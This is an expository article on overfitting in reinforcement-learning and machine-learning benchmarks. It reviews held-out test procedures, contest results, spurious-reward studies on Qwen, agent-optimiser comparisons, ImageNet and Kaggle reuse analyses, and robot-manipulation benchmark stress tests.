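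In another experiment, they trained five models, each on MATH problems of a different difficulty level. The models' average scores over all levels were nearly the same. On the hardest problems, however, the model that had trained on those same problems scored far higher than the others, so having seen the test questions still helped when the questions were hard. Models trained on hard problems also did well on easy ones, while those trained on easy problems struggled with hard ones.

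They also rewrote problems so that a familiar rule no longer applied, for example by changing the order of operations in arithmetic. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the larger model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the smaller one. In one example, the model used the ordinary order instead of the new one. All the models compared had already been trained with reinforcement learning, so the comparison cannot show whether that training caused the habit or the models had it from the start.

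## Do better methods stay better on tasks their designers did not tune on?

A policy that performs well on new levels may still come from a method that works on only one kind of game. To test the method itself, researchers have to train it from scratch on tasks that played no part in choosing its settings. Mania, Guy and Recht suspected that many published gains would disappear in such a test, but they didn't run one. Other researchers have run partial versions, with mixed results. Gains from tuning can carry over to closely related tasks, but a modest change to a task sometimes changes which method performs best.

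### Open and secret tests

Whiteson and colleagues proposed two procedures for testing methods. Both start with a probability distribution over environments, such as helicopter-hovering tasks with different winds. In the open procedure, everyone knows the distribution. Designers can draw as many environments from it as they like for tuning. An evaluator then draws new ones for the test, so designers can't customise a method to the test winds in advance.

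In the open procedure, designers can still customise a method to the distribution, which is a problem if the distribution matches reality poorly. If all the simulated winds are weak, the winning method may crash in a storm. In the secret procedure, designers therefore get a fixed set of tuning environments and never learn the distribution. This protects better against overfitting, but a neutral third party has to run the test and keep the distribution secret. Whiteson and colleagues think this is realistic mainly for competitions, and recommend the open procedure for comparing methods over many years.

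### An advantage that a single environment would hide

They tried the open procedure on tile coding, an old way of representing a continuous state. Tile coding lays several overlapping grids over the possible states, and the method learns one number for each cell. The designer normally has to specify the range the grids cover. If the car's position in Mountain Car runs from −1.2 to 0.6 but the grids run from −100 to 100, the whole valley fits into one or two cells, and the method can hardly distinguish one end from the other.

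Whiteson and colleagues wrote an adaptive version that stretches its grids whenever a value falls outside the current range. They compared it with two fixed versions. The "baseline" used one range wide enough for every environment in the experiment, and the "cheater" was given the exact range for each environment.

The environments were random variants of Mountain Car, Acrobot and Puddle World, a small navigation task. Each variant added noise to the effects of actions and distorted the observed numbers, for example by scaling or shifting them. Each version of tile coding had 3,024 settings, from 7 step sizes, 9 values of a parameter that spreads credit back over earlier steps, 4 numbers of grids, 4 numbers of cells and 3 ways of combining the variables. For each task, the researchers ran every setting once on each of 25 tuning environments, which took 75,600 runs per version. They then tested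 the best setting on 100 new environments.

The adaptive version clearly beat the baseline on all three tasks and roughly matched the cheater. An experiment on one environment would not have shown this advantage. The baseline's range would have been the exact range for that environment, so the baseline would have been identical to the cheater and adapting would have gained nothing.

Whiteson and colleagues say they designed the distribution to favour the adaptive version. The experiment therefore shows that testing on many environments can reveal a real advantage, but it does not show how often published rankings are wrong.

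### Averaging scores from different tasks

When methods are tested on many tasks, their scores are hard to combine because each task has its own reward scale. Suppose method X scores −120 on Mountain Car and 300 on a second task, while method Y scores −150 and 320. X has the higher average, 90 against 85. If the reward in Mountain Car were −0.1 per step instead of −1, the same behaviour would give Y the higher average, 152.5 against 144.

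Whiteson and colleagues suggest estimating how often one method outscores the other on the same randomly drawn environment, a measure that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. When they pooled variants of all three tasks, the adaptive setting with the highest average score was significantly worse in head-to-head comparisons than the setting that won the most. The drawback of this measure is that it counts a win by one point as much as a win by a thousand.

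### Five Atari games for tuning, fifty for testing

The Atari benchmark originally had a held-out test. In *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues tuned five versions of a simple learning method on five games. The versions differed mainly in how they described the state of the game. The researchers then tested all five versions on 50 other games, drawn at random from 123 suitable ones. They wrote that designers would ideally use the test games only once and change nothing afterwards.

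One version, DISCO, was built to detect objects on the screen and track their movement. Bellemare and colleagues report that it did reasonably well on the tuning games but showed "a dramatic reduction in performance" on unseen ones. The table gives its scores on the five games they single out.

| Game | Role | DISCO | Best of the other four versions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asterix | tuning | 755 | 987 |
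| Seaquest | tuning | 422 | 665 |
| Boxing | test | 12 | 44 |
| H.E.R.O. | test | 2,720 | 6,459 |
| Zaxxon | test | 70 | 3,365 |

DISCO was already last on both of these tuning games, so the test games did not overturn a ranking here. But they showed that DISCO could fall much further behind than it had on the tuning games. On Zaxxon, it scored 2% of the best result. Nobody tuned DISCO on Zaxxon, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from unsuitable settings and how much from limits of the method that tuning could not fix.

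In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) found that later researchers had applied the split between tuning and test games inconsistently. Some chose their settings using the whole set of games, and some tuned separately for each game. Machado and colleagues recommended going back to the split.

The split now gives less protection against overfitting than it once did, even to researchers who follow that advice. DQN's designers limited every reward to between −1 and 1 so that one step size could work in games with very different scores. They also let the agent act every four frames instead of every five, and Castro notes that four is now the usual setting. A new method that starts from such defaults benefits from years of experience with the whole benchmark, even if its own designers tune on only five games.

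### Contests with hidden tests

Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018), in *Gotta Learn Fast*, split 58 levels from the *Sonic the Hedgehog* games into 47 for training and 11 for testing. Designers could use the training levels as much as they liked. Each method then had a million time steps, about 18 hours of play, to learn each test level, and its score was its average reward over that time. The benchmark therefore measures both how well a method plays a new level at the start and how well it learns that level.

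| Method | Without training levels | With training levels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 1,489 | 3,128 |
| Rainbow | 2,749 | 2,969 |
| JERK | 1,904 | not applicable |

Rainbow scored nearly twice as much as PPO when both started from scratch. When both were first trained on the training levels, PPO scored slightly higher, but the difference was within the margin of error. JERK, a simple script that ignores the screen and replays the button sequences that have earned the most reward, scored higher than PPO did when PPO started from scratch. Human players averaged 7,438 after two hours of practice on the training levels.

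OpenAI then ran a contest on the same games, with a format that closely resembled the secret procedure. According to OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018), 229 teams submitted entries, about 20 per team, and saw their scores on five leaderboard levels. Because teams could easily overfit to those levels, OpenAI retested the top ten on 11 new levels that skilled designers had made for this test. The ranking changed, "but not to a large extent", and the leader stayed first.

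The leading entries were mostly tuned or extended versions of PPO and Rainbow. The second-place team adjusted a few of Rainbow's settings and added a layer to the network. It scored 4,446 on the new levels, 27% more than the standard Rainbow's 3,498. Its changes helped on levels the team had never seen, so they did not overfit if the target was Sonic levels in general. Nobody tested the entries on a different game. Only the top ten took the final test, so the results don't show how many of the other 219 entries had overfitted.

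*Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) describes a later contest that held out whole games. Entrants submitted their training code, and the organisers ran it on the 16 public Procgen games and four new ones that entrants could not see. On a scale from 0 to 1, the winner scored 0.61 on unseen levels and the organisers' PPO baseline scored 0.20. The runner-up scored 0.53 with ordinary PPO, a penalty on large weights and a careful search for settings. But the final score averaged all 20 games, so the hidden games counted for only a fifth of it, and the runner-up's whole lead over the baseline could have come from the public games.

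Hidden tests have also revealed overfitting in contests for language-model agents. In one contest that included StarCraft II and Super Mario, final scores were typically lower than live leaderboard scores, according to AIcrowd's *Final Results & Winner Announcement*. The organisers listed hard-coded solutions among the grounds for disqualification.

### One setting for every task

A cheaper safeguard is to stop designers from tuning separately for each task. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, run every setting of a method a few times on every task, choose the one setting with the best average, and rerun it with many new seeds. To put the tasks on a common scale, they replace each score $x$ on task $E$ with

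$$\mathrm{CDF}(x, E) = \frac{\text{number of recorded runs on } E \text{ that scored below } x}{\text{number of recorded runs on } E}$$

They tested this on six small tasks with four methods, running each setting 250 times, and simulated 10,000 papers by drawing from these runs. When they tuned separately for each task with three runs per setting, 47% of the simulated papers ranked the methods incorrectly on Acrobot. With 30 runs per setting, 22% still did. When they chose one setting for all six tasks, three tuning runs were enough for every simulated paper to have the correct overall ranking. This comparison slightly favors the benchmark, because a ranking averaged over six tasks is easier to get right than a ranking on one.

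One neural-network method looked reliable when Patterson and colleagues tuned it separately for each of six tasks, but it did worse than random play on two of them when they used a single setting for all six.

They also tuned the methods on two randomly chosen tasks and scored them on all six. This is closer to a held-out test, since four of the tasks played no part in tuning. The ranking of the methods varied widely between simulated papers, even with 100 tuning runs per setting, so the apparent winner depended heavily on which two tasks a researcher tuned on. Two tuning tasks are probably too few for a reliable held-out comparison, at least for methods as sensitive to their settings as these.

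Patterson and colleagues then used their benchmark to settle a dispute about DDPG, a method that adds noise to its actions to explore. Its designers had used Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise, which drifts gradually and so tends to push in the same direction for several steps. Others had replaced it with independent noise at every step and said this made no difference. Patterson and colleagues tried 36 settings on the 28 tasks of the DeepMind Control Suite and ran the chosen ones 30 times on each task. They found no meaningful difference overall. The drifting noise did better on only 10 of the 28 tasks, and its gain was large on only one, a two-legged running task, so a researcher who tested only that task could have reported a substantial improvement.

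The researchers choose each setting on the same tasks they use for scoring, so only the random seeds are new in the final runs. The benchmark prevents them from customising a method to individual tasks, but a method can still overfit the collection as a whole.

### Two versions of Hopper

In *Can we hop in general?*, Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) asked whether methods that work on one simulated Hopper also work on another. They chose four published methods whose designers had reported results on the Hopper in OpenAI's Gym library. The DeepMind Control Suite has its own Hopper, with one more joint and a reward that is always between 0 and 1. Gym ends the episode when the robot falls, but in the Control Suite the episode continues to 1,000 steps, and the robot earns nothing while it lies on the ground.

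Voelcker and colleagues trained each method with 30 seeds. On Gym's Hopper, two model-based methods, MBPO and ALM, did as well as SAC or better. On the other Hopper, SAC did poorly and the two model-based methods earned no reward. To test whether ending episodes at a fall explained the difference, they changed Gym's Hopper so that episodes continued after a fall. MBPO did worse, but SAC and ALM did about as well as before, so the treatment of falls can't explain the whole difference.

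The fourth method, DIAYN, gets no reward from the task and tries to learn a set of behaviours that are easy to tell apart. Its designers had reported that it learned a variety of moving skills on Gym's Hopper. On the Control Suite's version, it learned to contort the robot into different poses and hold them. Fixed poses are easy to tell apart, and this version has no early termination, so the robot can hold one until the end of the episode.

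This is some of the most direct evidence for the 2018 argument, because results on one Hopper were a poor guide to results on another robot with the same goal. But the second Hopper may be harder, since it gives useful reward less often, and a method can fail on a harder task without having overfitted an easier one. Voelcker and colleagues point out that a newer model-based method, TD-MPC2, does well on the second Hopper.

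Even two tasks with the same name can differ. Castro reports that in Atari games where the player has several lives, two popular software libraries end the training episode by default when the player loses a life, while two others continue until the game is over. In his experiments with DQN, this option had a large effect on the score. He calls this a gap between formalism and implementation. Researchers define a method for an abstract decision problem, but the code has to settle details the definition leaves open, such as how many frames the agent sees at once. He recommends that papers state these choices.

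He also compared DQN with Rainbow, its successor, on different groups of Atari games and found that the ranking could change dramatically with the choice of games. This shows how much researchers can affect a comparison by picking their own games. It doesn't show that Rainbow is no better on average, because anyone who searches enough small groups will find one on which the weaker method scores higher.

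### Methods that work in many domains

The strongest evidence that methods can be general comes from those that work on very different tasks with the same hyperparameters. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) presents DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment. It worked on more than 150 tasks with fixed hyperparameters and was the first method to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, introduces MR.Q. It used one set of hyperparameters on 118 tasks, including robot control and Atari games, and was competitive with more specialised methods.

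Even with a fixed setting, none of the 150 tasks is held out if the designers look at the results on all of them while choosing that setting. This matters less when the tasks are varied, because a setting that works for both a walking robot and an Atari game can't depend much on the peculiarities of either. Minecraft is the best candidate for a held-out task here, since DreamerV3's designers say they applied the method to it "out of the box".

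In *Discovering State-of-the-Art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025), Oh, Farquhar and colleagues automated the design of the learning rule. They trained many agents on Atari games and adjusted the rule that updated them until they learned better. They then froze the rule and used it to train new agents on other benchmarks. On Procgen, which they had not used to discover the rule, it outperformed the published methods they compared it with.

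This experiment tested the learning rule itself on benchmarks outside its discovery set, which is close to what the 2018 argument requires. If the rule had only exploited peculiarities of Atari, it would probably have done badly on Procgen. A second rule, discovered on a larger and more varied set of environments, performed better on other benchmarks. Cobbe and colleagues found with CoinRun that agents generalise better when they train on more levels, and the same seems true of learning rules that train on more environments. However, Atari and Procgen both consist of video games, so the result is weaker evidence about tasks such as controlling a real robot.

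### Rewards that work on one family of models

Language-model researchers can also vary or hold out the model that a method starts from. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed why this matters in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on maths problems and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Rewarding correct answers raised its accuracy by 29.1 percentage points, rewarding wrong answers by 24.1, and rewarding answers at random by 21.4.

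The same false rewards generally did not help models from the Llama and OLMo families. A researcher who tested a new reward only on Qwen could therefore have reported a gain of 20 points from a reward that carried no information about the answers. Shao and colleagues suggest that training strengthened a habit Qwen already had. Qwen often reasoned by writing out computer code, and its answers were more accurate when it did. After training it reasoned this way more often, even when the rewards were random.

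Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed a different explanation in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, that Qwen may have seen the test problems during pretraining. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of them. It could complete none of the problems published after its release. They then generated arithmetic problems that the model could not have memorised, and only correct rewards steadily improved its performance on these.

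In Chaudhry's later experiment, also on generated problems, random rewards made the model worse, which fits this result. The two explanations are compatible, because a model can have memorised problems and also have useful habits that almost any training brings out. Gan and Isola's experiments with random weight changes also suggest that memorisation is not the full explanation. Under either explanation, a gain shown only with Qwen on MATH-500 is weak evidence for a new training method.

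### Agents tuned on twelve tasks

Companies also improve language-model agents by changing the prompts, tools and code around the model, without retraining it. Automatic optimisers can do this by trying changes and keeping those that raise a score. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) gave three optimisers 200 trial runs each to improve an agent on 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work. They then tested the agents on those tasks and 10 new ones, giving them two attempts at each task.

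Wang and colleagues report the second test's results for all 22 tasks combined. Subtracting the results for the first 12 gives the success rate on the 10 new tasks.

| Agent | 12 tuning tasks | All 22 tasks | 10 new tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before optimisation | 62.5% | 56.8% | 50% |
| GEPA | 70.8% | 54.5% | 35% |
| Meta Harness | 66.6% | 68.2% | 70% |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 72.7% | 65% |

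GEPA improved the agent on the tuning tasks but made it worse on new ones. Its prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and contained lessons about individual tasks. Meta Harness made general repairs, such as better handling of faulty tool calls. It gained the least on the tuning tasks but did best on the new ones.

The numbers are small. GEPA's drop on the new tasks is three attempts out of 20, and Meta Harness beat RELAI-VCL there by one attempt. The contents of GEPA's prompt are better evidence of overfitting than the scores. Wang and colleagues work for RELAI, which makes RELAI-VCL, so they are not the neutral third party that the secret procedure requires. Strictly, the test also concerns the agents the optimisers produced, so it is closer to a test of policy overfitting.

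After a second round of tuning on all 22 tasks, GEPA's agent rose to 72.7% and RELAI-VCL's to 77.3%, while Meta Harness's fell to 59.1%. No tasks were left to hold out, so these scores can't show whether GEPA learned anything more general in the second round.

### A worked comparison of two methods

Suppose a researcher has a new method for controlling simulated legged robots and wants to know whether it is generally better than SAC. A fair comparison could go as follows.

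1. Write down the target distribution, for example robots with two to six legs, various masses and various floors. Generate 40 tasks from it and set 30 aside at random for the test.
2. Give the new method, SAC and a simple baseline such as ARS the same tuning budget. With 40 settings each and three runs per setting on each of the 10 tuning tasks, this takes 1,200 runs per method.
3. Choose one setting per method by its average normalised score. If the best value lies at the edge of the range, widen the range and search again, as Patterson and colleagues advise, and give the other methods the same number of extra runs.
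4. Freeze the code and settings. Run each method on the 10 tuning tasks with five new seeds.
5. Train each method from scratch on the 30 test tasks, with five seeds per task, and report the results whatever they are.

The whole comparison takes 4,200 runs, of which 3,600 go into tuning. The final test needs only 450.

It is better to spread the test runs over many tasks than to repeat a few tasks many times. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the true lead from task to task, $\sigma$ the standard deviation between runs of one method on one task, $T$ the number of tasks and $n$ the number of runs per method on each. The standard error of the average lead is

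$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2 + 2\sigma^2/n}{T}}$$

With scores between 0 and 1, and assuming $\tau = 0.15$ and $\sigma = 0.2$, 150 test runs per method give the following precision.

| Test tasks | Runs per task | Standard error of the lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 50 | 0.090 |
| 10 | 15 | 0.053 |
| 30 | 5 | 0.036 |

With 30 tasks, the researcher has about an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 0.10. Three tasks are too small a sample of the target distribution, so even unlimited runs on them would leave a standard error of 0.087.

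Suppose the new method leads SAC by 0.15 in the tuning runs, by 0.12 on the same tasks with new seeds, and by 0.04 on the test tasks. The drop of 0.03 with new seeds suggests that luck slightly inflated the tuning result. The further drop of 0.08 on the test tasks could mean that the method suits the tuning tasks better, but with a standard error of about 0.07, it could also be chance. The lead of 0.04 on the test tasks has a 95% interval from about −0.03 to 0.11, so the researcher could not yet claim a general improvement.

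The simple baseline, ARS, helps interpret such a result. If ARS does about as well as both methods on the test tasks, the tasks are probably too easy to show whether either method's extra complexity is useful, and the researcher needs a harder target distribution. If ARS falls far behind both, performance on the tasks does benefit from something that a linear policy or a simple search lacks, even though the comparison doesn't yet show a difference between the new method and SAC.

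## Does repeated use of the same benchmarks actually mislead researchers?

In theory, a benchmark's scores become less trustworthy each time researchers use them to improve a method. When researchers tested this in image recognition, the effect was much smaller than most of them had expected. Recht took part in that work soon after he, Mania and Guy had warned about overfitting to a handful of simulated robots. The results are the best reason to doubt that warning, although image benchmarks differ from simulated robots in important ways.

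### New images for old benchmarks

ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are collections of labelled images. For about a decade, researchers compared image classifiers on the same test images and used the results to design new classifiers. Hardt and Recht explain in their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) that this breaks the usual guarantee of a held-out test.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet to see how much harm reusing the old ones had done (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They took new images from the same sources and followed the original labelling instructions, collecting 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They then tested published classifiers from the whole decade. The table gives the percentage of images that some of these classifiers labelled correctly.

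| Benchmark | Classifier | Original images | New images | Original rank | New rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

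Every classifier did worse on the new images, but their ranking barely changed. If researchers had mainly been fitting the old test images, the newest classifiers should have lost the most accuracy, because they came after the most tuning. Instead, each percentage point gained on the original images corresponded to a gain of about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images.

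Those slopes look less favourable if we count mistakes. The best CIFAR-10 classifier made nearly three times as many mistakes on the new images (4.5% against 1.6%), while the weakest made less than twice as many. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model that fits both patterns. Each classifier has a skill $s$, and the difficulty of the images has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The accuracy is then

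$$\Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, the number inside the brackets falls by the same amount for every classifier. For both the best and the weakest CIFAR-10 classifier, it falls by 0.45.

They also measured how much the choice of images affects accuracy. They built three ImageNet test sets from one pool of correctly labelled photographs. The sets differed in how readily human labellers had matched each photograph to its category. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on one set, 3.2 points lower on another and 2.1 points higher on the easiest.

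This makes harder images the most likely cause of the drop, but Recht and colleagues could not rule out that reuse had inflated every classifier's score by about the same amount. In the Stanford AIMS Lab's terms, ImageNet was a *compass*, showing the direction of progress, but not a *certificate* of how well a classifier would do on new photographs.

### Hidden scores on Kaggle

Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning contests, provides a cleaner test. It randomly splits each contest's test data into two parts. Entrants see their scores on the public part throughout the contest, and their scores on the private part decide the winner. Because the split is random, a gap between the two scores is unlikely to come from harder examples in one part.

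Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the public and private scores in 120 contests. They looked most closely at 34 that used plain accuracy, the largest with 35,247 submissions. In most of these, the average gap was within two points, and the private score was higher about as often as the public one. Among the top 10% of submissions to the four most popular contests, the gaps were at most about one point. A stricter statistical test found more gaps than chance would produce, especially among the top submissions. There was probably some overfitting, but too little to matter much.

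Five contests had larger gaps. In one, the public and private data differed systematically, and the others had very small test sets. One of these test sets had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Recordings from the same person resemble each other, so the set was effectively much smaller than 4,000.

Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test examples. In a small simulation with only 100, the blogger levon003 (*train test split*, 2025) tried 24 settings of a classifier, kept the one with the best test score, and repeated this 600 times. The winning score was 1.5 points too high on average. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reports that overtuning also occurs in practice, in about 40% of hyperparameter searches.

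### Why reuse did so little harm

One explanation is that researchers keep testing similar models. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, whereas the figure would have been 62% if their mistakes had been independent. A new classifier that resembles an old one will get lucky on mostly the same images, so testing it adds little to the chance of a misleadingly high score.

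In the earlier example of 20 equally good variants, the best one appeared to gain 650 points because chance affected each variant's score independently. If the scores had a correlation of 0.75, the expected false gain would be half as large.

This protection is probably weaker in reinforcement learning. Small differences between agents grow during training, so luck affects each variant separately, and even a slightly changed method can get a very different result from the same seed.

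Another explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that researchers mostly respond to results that beat the current record and ignore the rest, so they learn less about the test set than you'd expect from the number of submissions. This could apply to reinforcement learning too, but it doesn't prevent overfitting if the record itself depends on a quirk of the simulator.

### Fifty thousand images and six tasks

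A standard bound shows why the size of the benchmark matters so much. Suppose a researcher scores $k$ candidates on $n$ test cases, with every score between 0 and 1. For a single candidate, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its measured average is off by $\epsilon$ or more to $2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. The chance that this happens to at least one of the $k$ candidates is at most $k$ times as large. If we set that to a failure probability $d$ and solve for $\epsilon$, we get

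$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/d)}{2n}}$$

The table gives this error for $d = 0.05$.

| Candidates | 50,000 images | 60 tasks | 6 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.006 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.30 | 0.94 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.013 | 0.38 | more than 1 |

With 50,000 images, a researcher can test a thousand classifiers and still know the accuracy of each to within about one percentage point. With six tasks, the bound allows an error nearly as large as the whole scale. Even for a single method that nobody had tuned, it allows an error of 0.55. To reduce the error to 0.1 for a thousand candidates, the researcher would need about 530 tasks.

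The bound is a worst case, so the real error on six tasks may be much smaller, particularly if a method does about equally well on every task it is meant for. The bound is also loose for image classifiers. It allows about 550 classifiers to be tested if each score must be within one percentage point of the true accuracy, whereas a more exact calculation by Mania, Miller and colleagues allows 257,397 for classifiers with 75.6% accuracy.

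The bound also depends on two assumptions that reinforcement-learning research usually violates. The first is that the test cases are independent draws from the target distribution. People chose the six MuJoCo tasks by hand, and all six reward forward movement in the same simulator. Running more seeds and episodes gives more precise estimates of the six scores but doesn't increase $n$ beyond six.

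It also assumes that the researcher fixes all the candidates before seeing any results, but in practice researchers look at one score and then design the next method. Mania, Miller and colleagues note that a simple strategy of this kind can bias scores by as much as $\sqrt{k/n}$, up to a constant. For a thousand candidates and 50,000 images, that is about 0.14, compared with 0.01 when the candidates are fixed in advance. For a thousand candidates and six tasks, it is far more than 1.

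Tuning on the training simulator is worse still, because a reinforcement-learning researcher can watch what goes wrong in the simulator that produces the final score and adjust the method accordingly. Mania, Guy and Recht did this when they subtracted the survival bonus for ARS. An ImageNet researcher learns only a single number about images that the classifier has never trained on.

Drawing new episodes of Walker2d would not repeat the ImageNet experiment, because they would come from the same environment. The closest equivalent is a different version of the task. When Voelcker and colleagues switched to another version of Hopper, two methods that had matched or beaten SAC earned no reward. The choice of task can also affect comparisons on image and language benchmarks. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) reports that choosing different tasks can significantly change how methods compare on several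 popular benchmarks.

### Moving the blocks

In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested robot benchmarks separately for two kinds of overfitting. Sample overfitting means fitting the particular test cases, while distribution overfitting means fitting the narrow range of conditions they come from.

On CALVIN, a simulated robot arm gets chains of five instructions, and its score is the average number it completes per chain. During training, the blocks on the table can start anywhere within a range, but the official test always puts them in the same places. Jiang and colleagues first drew new chains of instructions from the official generator. Then they used the official chains but moved the blocks to other positions within the training range.

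| Policy | Official test | New instruction chains | Blocks moved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X-VLA (2026) | 4.17 | 4.18 | 3.14 |
| GR-1 (2024) | 3.24 | 3.14 | 2.50 |
| RoboFlamingo (2024) | 2.37 | 2.30 | 1.87 |

New chains made little difference to the scores, as with new samples on Kaggle, but moving the blocks lowered every score. On LIBERO, another popular benchmark, new starting states drawn from the official generator changed the success rates of three policies by less than one percentage point.

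Jiang and colleagues point out that later policies lost more on CALVIN. This is true in absolute terms, but X-VLA also started with a higher score. As a share of the original score, the drops were 25%, 23% and 21%, a weak trend among three policies, two of them from the same year. The policies stayed in the same order, but X-VLA's lead over RoboFlamingo shrank from 1.80 tasks to 1.27, so only about 70% of the apparent progress carried over. On the new ImageNet photographs, by contrast, the leads had grown slightly.

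Jiang and colleagues found a similar problem on SimplerEnv, where the robot has to stack a green block on a yellow one. When the blocks started on top of other blocks instead of on the table, X-VLA's success rate fell from 59.7% to 31.3%, and the success rate of Dexbotic, another strong policy, fell from 44.8% to 27.4%. The two weaker policies' success rates hardly changed, but when the instruction was reversed to yellow on green, one lost about half of its successes and the other about a third. Both changes resemble situations in the training data. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the single fixed camera makes height hard to judge, so the better policies may have learned to assume that blocks rest on the table.

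A high score on LIBERO is weak evidence that a robot understands instructions. Jiang and colleagues trained a small network that cannot read instructions and receives only a code for each task. It came within one point of the best published result on three of the benchmark's four parts. They reported the saved version of the network with the highest test score, as the benchmark's rules allow. This selection raised its average from 95.1% to 97.6%. A 2.5-point gain would be enough to set a record on some parts of LIBERO, where the best scores are already above 99%.

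These policies learned mostly by imitating demonstrations, and Jiang and colleagues did not retrain them under the new conditions. The study is therefore evidence that policies overfit in robotics, but only indirect evidence that reinforcement-learning methods overfit their benchmarks. It does show that a benchmark can pass the kind of test that reassured researchers about Kaggle and still make progress look greater than it is.

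### PPO and SAC outside the simulators

Some of the best-known reinforcement-learning methods have worked outside the few simulated tasks used as benchmarks, which suggests that researchers were not only fitting their methods to those tasks. OpenAI introduced PPO in 2017 with tests on simulated robots and Atari games. It then used PPO to train a controller for a real robot hand and, in 2022, to fine-tune InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, using human preferences. GRPO is a variant of PPO that keeps its clipping. In 2018, the developers of SAC used it to teach a real four-legged robot to walk in about two hours.

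This is good evidence against the strongest version of the worry. A method that worked only because of peculiarities of HalfCheetah would be very unlikely to help a language model follow instructions. But engineers adjusted the settings for each new use, so the general method transferred, but not the exact version that had scored well on the benchmark.

The record also provides little evidence about whether small leads on the benchmark meant anything. PPO's success with language models doesn't show that its lead over TRPO on Hopper predicted that success, especially since most of the lead came from additions that Engstrom and colleagues could also apply to TRPO. PPO was also simpler to implement and had good public code, which helps a method spread whether or not it learns better.

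Researchers have also published many variants of PPO and SAC that beat the originals on the usual tasks but never caught on. Suppose 200 variants beat the originals and five became widely used. That could mean the benchmark is good at finding useful ideas. But if one in 40 of all variants were useful, 200 picked at random would also include about five useful ones. To know whether the benchmark helped, we would need to know how often variants that did badly on it would have worked elsewhere, and researchers rarely publish those variants or try them on anything else.

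We also can't conclude that the other 195 had overfitted. Some may have improved results, but too little to justify replacing code that already worked. Others may have been too complicated or needed too much computation. The tests on tasks the methods weren't tuned for are more informative than a method's popularity because they measure whether a gain carries over.

### Specialising on purpose

None of this needs to be a problem for someone who has only one target task, because customising a method to the task it will perform is not overfitting.

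Researchers in heating control, for example, often choose one building, connect it to a simulator, and show that an agent can save energy while keeping the occupants comfortable, according to Taboga and colleagues. If the owner only wants to control that building, it doesn't matter that the agent's settings would be wrong for the one next door.

The drawback is that every new building needs its own simulated copy, and policies trained in one building rarely work in another. The simulated copy can also be wrong. Taboga and colleagues cite a case in which policies trained in a carefully calibrated simulator worked directly in real buildings, but also a review of more than a hundred deployments that found inconsistent savings. A specialist therefore still needs a held-out test, in this case in the real building over a season that nobody used for tuning.

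Specialisation misleads readers when a paper presents the result as evidence that one learning method is better than another. If every research group tunes its own method to its own building, readers can't tell whether the method, the building or the tuning caused a difference in results.

### Recht's later views

In February 2018, a month before the ARS paper, *The Policy of Truth* (Recht, 2018) called policy gradient "nothing more than random search dressed up in mathematical symbols and lingo". Recht was shocked that researchers had not ruled it out in 1993. His dismissal was a poor practical forecast, since PPO and GRPO are both policy-gradient methods. The comparison with random search has more support, because evolution strategies and even random guessing have come close to PPO and GRPO on some language-model tasks.

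Recht's view of test sets changed more clearly. In a 2023 blog post that levon003 quotes, he says the ImageNet results left him "frankly flabbergasted". He concludes that it is "incredibly hard to adaptively overfit to a test set", but also that benchmarks cannot predict how models will perform on new data. levon003 thinks the second claim goes too far, because many companies keep refreshing their test data to resemble what their models will face, and scores on such data can be an excellent guide to performance.

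In the same post, Recht separates three problems that people call overfitting. A test set of limited size gives a noisy score, researchers can adapt to a test set by looking at it too often, and new data can differ from the old. His research on ImageNet mainly reassured him about the second problem. The 2018 warning about a small suite of six simulated robot tasks is closer to the third, because it concerns how methods would do on different tasks.

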